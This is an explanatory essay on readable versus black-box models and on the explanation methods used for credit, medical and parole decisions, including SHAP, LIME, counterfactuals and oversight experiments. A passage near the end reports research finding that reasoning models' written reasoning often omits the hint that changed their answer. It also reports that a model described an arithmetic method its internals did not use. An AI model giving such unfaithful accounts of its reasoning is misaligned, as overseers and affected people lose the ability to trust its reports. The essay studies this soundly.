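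In the earlier example, the lender's trees predict correctly for 82% of people and the best scorecard for 80%, so the scorecard makes 2,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants. That total doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. The table gives two invented scorecards, both right 80% of the time.

| Per 100,000 applicants | Trees | Cautious scorecard | Generous scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, but would have repaid | 12,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
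| Approved, but defaulted | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 18,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If a good loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs $5,000, the cautious scorecard costs the lender $1 million more than the trees, and the generous one costs $10 million more. With the cautious scorecard, the lender also refuses 2,000 more applicants who would have repaid their loans. A mandate for readable models that slightly reduced accuracy could therefore harm some of the applicants it was meant to protect.

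Benchmark results are harder to convert into numbers of people affected, because they rarely measure the share of wrong decisions. As a rough guide, suppose the best possible model for a lender is wrong for 15% of applicants and TabArena's average margins apply. The explainable boosting machine would then be wrong for about 17.5% and LightGBM for about 16.4%, a difference of nearly 1,200 applicants per 100,000. The gap for a particular lender could easily be zero or twice as large.

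Two equally accurate models can also make different decisions. If a scorecard and the trees each misclassify 18,000 applicants, with no overlap, they disagree about 36,000. In practice many of their mistakes would overlap, but a lender that switched to an equally accurate scorecard would still approve some people it used to refuse and refuse some it used to approve.

### Medicine, images and text

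Medical records, like credit files, are mostly tabular, and Rudin cites research in which logistic regression predicted as well as deep neural networks. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabPFN-3, a newer and more complicated model, on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). A hospital therefore can't assume that the newest and most complicated model will be the most accurate on its own patients. Both models are black boxes, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose.

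Images are different because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, and that the choice of algorithm matters much more for photographs and sound recordings than for tables. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, argues that researchers have made image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Rudin's example is the network that recognises sparrows. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

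The bird network is a narrower achievement than a four-line rule list that matches COMPAS. It keeps most of the original black box and adds a readable final step, so it isn't surprising that it keeps most of the accuracy. Its accuracy is also compared with that of the network it came from, which may not be the best available. A mandate might require a final step of this kind for chest X-rays, but nobody has a points table that matches a neural network's accuracy on them.

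The evidence is weakest for text, because none of these comparisons tests readable models on free text such as job applications or medical notes. One option is to extract facts from the text, such as years of experience or qualifications, and feed them to a scorecard. If employees extract the facts, the whole process stays readable but becomes slow. If a language model does it, the applicant can check whether the facts are right but can't see why the model extracted those facts and not others. Either way, the scorecard can't use information that the extracted facts leave out, and how much that matters probably varies a lot between tasks.

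### Readable models and better data

Most benchmarks give every method the same fixed dataset. Rudin objects that in real projects, analysts study the results, correct faults in the data and start again. A readable model makes those faults easier to find. If a scorecard awarded extra points for missed payments, for instance, an analyst would soon ask whether one branch had been reversing the codes. Correcting the entries could improve accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

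Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of these data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, because the team corrected errors and discovered that some of its assumptions about the data were false. The most accurate models the team found were sparse models that used inputs developed during this process.

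Rudin doesn't give a figure for the improvement, and one project can't show how common such gains are. A bank could also use a scorecard to clean up its data and then train several hundred decision trees on the result, keeping any extra accuracy from the trees. The example is therefore a better argument for building a readable model during development than for deploying one. But data continue to change after a model goes into use, and staff are more likely to notice a new fault if they can read the model making the decisions.

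## Can explanations of a black box serve as legal reasons?

A lender that uses a complex decision-tree model because no scorecard performs as well must still give refused applicants a reason. Because the model is so complicated, a separate program usually generates that reason. Whether the reason is good enough depends partly on its purpose, since one that justifies a refusal may not tell the applicant how to get approved.

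### How a program finds a reason

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. A lender can build one by running perhaps 10,000 applications through its trees and training a short rule list to predict the trees' outputs instead of who repaid. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of new applications on which the two models agree. LIME, a popular method, builds a surrogate for a single applicant. Like the second lender's program in the three-lender example, it has the model score many slightly altered copies of the application. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores and gives the weights as the explanation.

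Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, treats the inputs as the team. It needs a reference group of other people's files. For any set of inputs, the program keeps the applicant's own values for those inputs, fills in the rest from the reference group, and averages the model's output. If v stands for that average, then with two inputs, debt and a late payment:

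debt's share = ½ × [v(debt) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(late payment)]

The program measures how much debt adds when it comes first and when it comes second, then averages the two. With more inputs, it averages over every possible order.

A counterfactual program searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that in practice these programs use shortcuts and may not find it. Comparing changes also requires a scale, because the data don't determine whether $5,000 of debt is a bigger change than six months in a job. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) therefore recommends offering several different counterfactuals in many situations.

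### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose model A refuses only applicants with both high debt and a late payment, while model B refuses anyone with at least one of these problems. Both models refuse an applicant who has both. Each model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the reference group consists of people with neither problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 |
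| v(debt) | 0 | 1 |
| v(late payment) | 0 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Debt's share | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ |
| Late payment's share | ½ | ½ |
| What would reverse the refusal | Correcting either problem | Correcting both problems |

The two models' Shapley values are identical and correct, but their counterfactuals show that an applicant who pays off the debt will get a loan under model A and be refused again under model B.

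The shares also depend on the reference group. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with all its applicants, of whom 80% have high debt and 20% have a late payment, with no connection between the two. For model A, debt's share is then 0.12 and the late payment's is 0.72, or 86% of the total. The late payment's share is larger because late payments are rarer than high debt in this group, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

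### Which reason should the notice state?

Under model A, a notice that mentioned only debt would leave out the late payment, without which the applicant would have got the loan. A notice that listed both would be accurate, and would probably satisfy the US duty to state the principal reasons, but the applicant might conclude that both needed fixing. The best notice needs two sentences: "We refused your application because you have high debt and a recent late payment. If you had had only one of these problems, we would have approved it." Under model B, the second sentence would have to be "Either one would have been enough for us to refuse."

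*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a more formal version of this distinction, separating necessary from sufficient reasons. It finds that nearly all existing counterfactual programs produce one kind of sufficient reason. Under model A, lower debt is sufficient for approval but not necessary, since a clean payment record would also be enough. A program that reports only the debt is accurate but omits the other way to gain approval.

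If the late payment left out of the explanation was the bank's own mistake, an applicant told only about debt may spend a year paying it off and never dispute the record.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) traces the difference to purpose. Principal reasons justify a decision by naming what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals give advice, which assumes that people can change one thing at a time. An applicant who changes jobs to earn $5,000 more also resets their length of employment to zero, and the model may refuse the new application for that reason. An applicant who waits for a raise increases both income and length of employment, and may need less extra income than the counterfactual suggested.

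To give better advice, the lender would have to collect more personal data about the applicant's life. It could offer many counterfactuals instead, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of them would reveal the model. In either case, the lender decides what to disclose and may do so in its own interest.

A notice should therefore first state what counted against the applicant, then add a counterfactual where one is available. Providing a counterfactual is easy when the model has two inputs, but with 200 there may be dozens of combinations of changes that would have altered the result, and someone has to choose which to include.

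### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's claim that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" holds for a surrogate of the whole model, but an explanation of one decision can be exactly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) objects to Rudin's criticism on similar grounds, treating explanations of single decisions as useful in their own right. It compares them with human experts' explanations, which are also imperfect, and recommends testing and refining them. The owner of a model can test whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, so the critics' charge that any match is a matter of chance, described in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), goes too far. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, provide ways to estimate the match from a sample of cases. The estimate depends on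 which cases the sample contains, so a method that does well on typical applicants may do badly on unusual ones.

More seriously, a true explanation may tell people very little. Suppose a lender truthfully says that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval, and the applicant pays off $6,000. If the model could be any set of decision trees, however intricate, it might still refuse the applicant, even though it would have approved them had they paid off exactly $5,000.

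Günther and colleagues formalize this worry by defining an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the decision alone does not. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and that counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth models whose scores can change arbitrarily sharply. This holds for any finite number of explanations. Both methods become informative when the trees' depth or the sharpness of the score changes is limited.

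Real lenders' trees have limited depth, so these results describe the worst case and don't show that every notice is uninformative. They also suggest supplementing the explanation with a guarantee about the model. If the lender had built its model so that lower debt never hurts an applicant, the person who paid off $6,000 could count on approval if nothing else in the file or the model had changed. This constraint is one of the light ones at the far end of Rudin's spectrum of interpretability, and a law could require it without requiring a model that people can read from start to finish.

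### The explanation of COMPAS that relied on race

Rudin's main example of a false explanation is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters couldn't see the formula, so they fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The model predicted whether a person would score above "low" from race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

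That regression is a surrogate, and it shows how the scores vary, not what COMPAS computes. ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which contradicts Rudin and colleagues' objection that the regression assumed a straight-line relationship with age. A related objection still holds, because the middle band is very wide. By Rudin and colleagues' own estimate, the raw COMPAS score falls by about 0.82 between the ages of 25 and 45, which is more than the typical error of their models (about 0.5). Black defendants in these data tended to be younger. If that was also true within the bands, the race coefficient would include some of the effect of age.

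Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506, and three other methods gave similar results. Two surrogates can thus imitate COMPAS almost equally well although only one uses race, so high fidelity to a model's outputs can't show which inputs the model used.

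This weakens the accusation but doesn't clear COMPAS, because the formula is secret. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica's article, also concludes that the reporters failed to show racial bias.

ProPublica's other main finding did not rely on a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. People can dispute whether that gap is unfair, but ProPublica calculated it by counting scores and outcomes, so a mistake about the formula cannot affect it.

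The ProPublica case is weaker evidence about explanation duties than Rudin suggests. ProPublica had to guess how the model worked from the outside, whereas a lender explaining its own model can check whether race is among the inputs and change any input to see what happens. The narrower lesson is that a notice should never take its reasons from a surrogate that nobody has checked against the model.

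### When explanations disagree

Lenders that can query their own models still have to choose an explanation method, and the methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

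The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One of their measures was

feature agreement = number of inputs on both top-k lists ÷ k

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, the methods did fairly well on this measure with k set to 5. That means little, because two lists of five drawn at random from seven inputs would agree on 71% of their entries on average. The order of the inputs is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which have 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions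 mattered.

Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the inputs, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. A regulator could resolve this by specifying what an explanation must measure. US rules partly do so by approving two comparisons for scorecards, but neither US nor EU law specifies what lenders should measure for a model made of several hundred trees.

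Specifying the question would not remove every conflict. Suppose a lender's files contain both total debt and monthly repayments, which rise and fall together. One model may rely on total debt, while an equally accurate version retrained the next month relies on repayments. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If the ranking stays the same after retraining, it must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked.

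A notice only has to be accurate about the model the lender used, so this instability isn't a breach in itself. But two people with identical files could receive different main reasons a month apart. Readable models have the same problem. The theorem also covers Lasso, a standard way to build short weighted sums, which may give all the weight to one of the two inputs.

### Explainers with an interest in the outcome

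Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a lender explaining a refused loan can choose among many defensible explanations. Because the applicant may use the explanation to sue, the lender has a strong incentive to choose one that nobody will contest. They contrast this with a hospital's engineers debugging a model, who want the explanation to be accurate.

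Their experiments show how much choice there is among explanations. On the German credit data, an ordinary black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from a set of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model that was right 96% of the time looked much like those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything.

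Researchers have also shown that a company can deliberately make its explanations misleading. The argument from ambiguity is more worrying for regulators, because a lender that picks the most convenient of 100 true counterfactuals hasn't lied, and a rule requiring accuracy wouldn't prohibit this.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that inspection would help. An examiner needs to submit test cases to the model to check an explanation, and an examiner who can do that may as well test the model for discrimination directly. This is convincing as advice to supervisors, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. An examiner with the same access could check whether the stated reasons made any difference to that refusal.

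They conclude that anyone who wants to leave the deployer no discretion must forbid black boxes and favour interpretable models. But they say they know of no research on how interpretable models fare when the explainer has an interest in the outcome. The scorecard example, in which the lender could give either income or history as the main reason, suggests that some discretion would remain even with an interpretable model. The applicant could at least see the whole table, though, and notice what the lender had left out.

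### What attributions cannot tell an applicant

People often read a feature attribution as advice. If debt counted heavily against the application, they infer that paying off debt should help. Models A and B show that this inference can fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it fails very generally for methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average. Second, if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share must depend only on that input's effect.

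Suppose someone uses the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Let p be the chance of a correct judgement that the person can guarantee for every model where raising the input helps, and q the same guarantee for every model where it hurts. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the applicant. It requires inputs that vary continuously and a flexible model, such as a neural network. It doesn't apply to weighted sums, for which the attributions give the right answer.

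Because a guarantee for every conceivable model is a demanding standard, the researchers also tested real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and took 20 cases from each dataset. For each input they tested, they moved the value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction raised the score. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

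A lender can check directly whether less debt would have helped an applicant by reducing the debt in the file and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's scores can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether it responds noticeably to small changes in any of ten inputs. For tabular data, this would take little computation. Counterfactuals checked this way therefore have a much firmer basis than advice drawn from attributions.

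Shapley values can still be useful as principal reasons. For a scorecard, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference group's average. If the reference group is all applicants, this difference is the shortfall used in one of the two methods that US regulators have approved. A lender can reasonably argue that SHAP extends that method to models that don't assign separate points to each input. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute this argument, because US law doesn't require a principal reason to show what would have changed the outcome. But an applicant who reads "debt" on the notice will probably take it as advice to reduce debt, and nothing on the notice warns against that.

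### A language model's account of its own decision

A bank that used a language model to assess applications could ask it for reasons. The answer would read like a letter from a loan officer, but the model generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what produced the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A fluent account can therefore leave out the factor that changed the answer. The figures are a poor guide to the error rate a bank would see today, because both models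 are now old and the test used quiz questions rather than loan applications.

A bank could adapt the test by removing the postcode from 1,000 refused applications and running each one several times, since a language model's answers can vary by chance. If some refusals became approvals although the stated reasons had never mentioned the postcode, those reasons would be incomplete. But if the stated reason is debt and the model still refuses the applicant after the bank lowers the debt in the file, the reason may be false, or the model may work like model B and have a second sufficient reason.

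### Reasons from inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal components instead of its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic paper from 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some components estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That explanation sounded reasonable, but the internal evidence showed it was false.

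That is what a court would want from an expert examining a disputed refusal. But the researchers found their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a lender owes reasons to every refused applicant. The expert would also have to show that a component represented something like debt, and that altering it changed the decision. For now, such work seems more useful for investigating a suspect model than for writing refusal notices.

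Better tools could describe the network more accurately, but the lender would still have to decide which part of the description to put in the notice. Even with Models A and B, which have no hidden parts, the lender has to decide whether to tell the applicant about the debt, the late payment or both.

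## Do reasons and readable models help people find errors and discrimination?

An accurate reason or a readable model protects people only if someone uses it to find a mistake and persuades somebody to correct it. This could be the official who works with the model, the applicant or prisoner who received the score, or an auditor who examines the model afterwards. Experiments on officials and clinicians have mostly had discouraging results, and there is little evidence about applicants, but reasons and readable models probably help auditors the most.

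### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of readable models, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online and asked them to estimate what apartments in New York City had sold for. Most participants were shown predictions from a model that calculated the price as a weighted sum. These participants all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but only some could see the formula. The formula used either two of the facts, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, or all eight.

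People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. They would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely, because its predictions were better than theirs.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Some participants could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which was enough information to spot the problem. But in three of the four experiments, they corrected the mistake less than participants who saw only the predicted price.

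| Experiment | People | What was new | Who corrected the mistake less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People who saw the formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US average | People who saw the formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | People who saw the formula, but only if they got no warning |

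The differences were fairly small, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. That would explain why the warning helped and why, in the first two experiments, people did worst when they saw all eight inputs with their weights.

The participants were not estate agents and had only just met the model. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may have more attention for the applicant's file. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that its staff will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read it. The experiments suggest two inexpensive precautions: having the officer form a view before seeing the score, and flagging unusual files.

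### Professionals who could see the discrimination

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre led the study. The applicants were real people who had done sums and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, about a third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

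The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic. A man might get two pluses for gender and a woman two minuses. The professionals still followed this AI as readily as the fair one. Its influence was modest, since they picked a better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two steps apart. But it was enough to reverse which gender they favoured. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

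Everyone who had an AI also saw explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations added. But it does show that people may act on a weight for gender even when they can see it on the screen. They may have had a financial motive, because following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

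That is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on human supervisors to notice and override bad outputs. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends three measures that don't depend on the model being readable: clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

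### Clinicians and biased models

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in one experiment (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an image-based explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with an explanation.

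The gain of about two points from explaining the biased model could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even with explanations, the clinicians did much worse than they had with no model.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

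Simple warnings may work better than explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI. Those warned that the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe another experiment, in which people given an explanation of how an algorithm worked still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

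Human oversight can also succeed. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which families to investigate. Workers who had an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities by race, gender and income than workers without it. Their disparities were also smaller than those the algorithm would have produced by itself, though not every such difference was statistically significant. The experiment tested whether having an algorithm helped, so it doesn't show whether explanations or a readable model would have helped further.

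### A parole experiment with too few decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for explanations. The researchers asked 48 people without professional experience to grant or refuse parole in three ways: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The gap between each participant's refusal rates for Black and white prisoners averaged 27 percentage points when participants decided alone and 14 when they had both the recommendation and the chart.

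However, each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would have no bias, but with only four prisoners from each group, their refusal rates for the two groups would usually differ. The table compares the gaps in the experiment with the average gaps that coin tosses would produce.

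| | Decisions per person | Average gap in the experiment | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With the AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With the AI and the chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant distortion from the unequal numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the coin tosses, which reproduce the racial gap in refusals almost exactly. The participants may well have become fairer, but this measure is weak evidence of it. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

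### What refused applicants do with reasons

Knowing their own history gives applicants one advantage over officials. Someone who has never missed a payment will immediately recognise a stated reason of "missed payments" as a mistake.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an experiment on how well consumers find mistakes in credit decisions. Some cases contained wrong data about the applicant, and others contained a flaw in the algorithm's logic. The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with a control group. A list of the data that the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but flawed logic easier to challenge, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by AFIA, an Australian finance industry body.

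A long list may make one wrong entry hard to spot, even while it shows clearly what kinds of information the algorithm considers. Real applicants would probably find wrong entries more easily than these participants did, because they would be checking their own files. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) notes that the extra information also made consumers more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. This is more worrying, because it means an explanation can make people feel better able to challenge a decision while making one type of error harder to find.

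Experts disagree about which explanations would help most. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, one expert liked counterfactuals because they let consumers check whether their data are correct. Another thought that a counterfactual about something the person can't change hardly counts as an explanation.

The second objection is stronger in prisons. ProPublica reports that TIGER, the risk score that Louisiana uses in parole, relies on factors that prisoners cannot change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation. One prisoner, Calvin Alexander, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Even a perfect explanation of his score would have given him nothing to correct or improve. Civil rights lawyers also fear that TIGER will harm Black prisoners more, because the factors it measures already differ by race.

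Little is known about whether people understand the reasons they receive today. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* summarises a survey of 2,199 US cardholders in which nearly two-thirds said they had little or no understanding of how card companies decide on requests for a higher limit. The process is unfamiliar to them even though US lenders must give reasons when they refuse such a request. But many of these cardholders may never have been refused, and the figure doesn't measure how well people understand a refusal notice after reading it.

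In Europe, people used to have difficulty getting any explanation. For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed data protection authorities in 30 countries, of which 21 replied, and interviewed experts from privacy organisations. Most respondents thought that people who asked about an automated decision should receive many kinds of information. In practice, organisations rarely or never provided most of these kinds, often citing trade secrets. Organisations may disclose more now, because the research ended in July 2021, well before the Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation.

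Few figures exist on how many people ask for an explanation, or get a decision overturned after receiving one, so the claim that explanation duties lead to corrections rests mainly on reasoning and individual cases. The claim could be true even if very few people complain, because a lender that expects some complaints may take more care with everyone's data. But nobody has measured that effect well enough to know its size.

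### How often a long form contains an error

Rudin's warning about data entry depends on simple arithmetic. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

share of forms with at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of entries. A form with 130 entries contains 1.3 errors on average, and only about 27% of such forms are free of errors.

| Entries | Example | Forms with at least one error |
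|---|---|---|
| 130 | Roughly the full COMPAS questionnaire | 73% |
| 26 | Items behind the COMPAS violence subscales | 23% |
| 6 | The number of inputs that equivant gives for its risk assessment | 6% |
| 3 | The scorecard in the three-lender example | 3% |

The 73% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If a clerk opens the wrong prisoner's file, many entries on the form will be wrong together. In the extreme case, every entry would be wrong on 1% of the forms and the rest would have no errors. The error rate per entry would still be 1%, but only 1% of the forms would contain an error.

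Many errors are also harmless, because a wrong answer can't change a risk score that doesn't use it, and most of the COMPAS questionnaire is about needs. Each entry usually matters more in a short model. On the three-line scorecard, an applicant loses 15 of the 75 available points if one missed payment is wrongly recorded. Shortening a form makes errors rarer and easier to find, but the remaining ones may do more damage.

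### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes the best-known COMPAS error, which was not a typing mistake. In July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". He had been in prison since he was 16, and in his 26 years there he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction.

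The score depended partly on question 19, which asked the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The evaluator had ticked yes. The form already accounted for the official disciplinary record, so question 19 added only the evaluator's opinion, which in this case contradicted the record.

According to Washington Monthly, Rodríguez showed that the error had affected his score, although Rudin and colleagues write that he could not. The formula was secret, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners, which few people in his position could do. He was able to only because he had been in prison long enough to know prisoners who would let him see their forms. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When an evaluator changed another man's answer to that question from yes to no, the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

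A short published model would have spared him that work, because he or his lawyer could have looked up how many points question 19 was worth. Publication alone would not have changed the answer on his form. Anyone reviewing the model might also have asked why it used an evaluator's opinion of a prisoner's discipline as well as the disciplinary record.

The usefulness of an explanation would have depended on its wording. The board gave him a true reason, a high score for misconduct, but a prisoner can't tell from that which answer produced the score. US lenders aren't allowed to give a reason like that, because they have to name the factors behind a low score. A notice that cited the answer to question 19 would have shown him where the mistake was. A counterfactual would have been better still, because it would have shown him how far the score would fall if the answer were no.

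The system failed him most clearly on the right of correction. In September 2016, a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change before his next hearing, but nobody changed it, even after he filed a formal grievance. He needed a deadline, a duty to recalculate the score, and someone with the power to enforce both. A right to correct factual data might not have been enough, since the evaluator could have defended the answer as a judgement.

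Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time it released him. A corrected form might have freed him six months earlier, but a low score doesn't guarantee release. In a Vera Institute study of 168 parole hearings, cited in San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, most of the people whom boards refused had low COMPAS scores. The law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around New York's parole version of COMPAS six years after Rodríguez's release, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

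### What auditors can see in a short rule list

Auditors have more time than loan officers and can look at many cases, and a readable model can help them find faults. In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that the model put too high a value on extra bathrooms, so they could design apartments that it would misprice. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The formula helped the researchers even though it seems to have distracted participants.

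An auditor would quickly see that the four-line rule list from Broward County treats men and women differently, since the first rule applies only to men aged 18 to 20. It would be much harder to see whether the list disadvantages a racial group, because it uses prior offences rather than race, and the number of offences on a person's record depends partly on the police.

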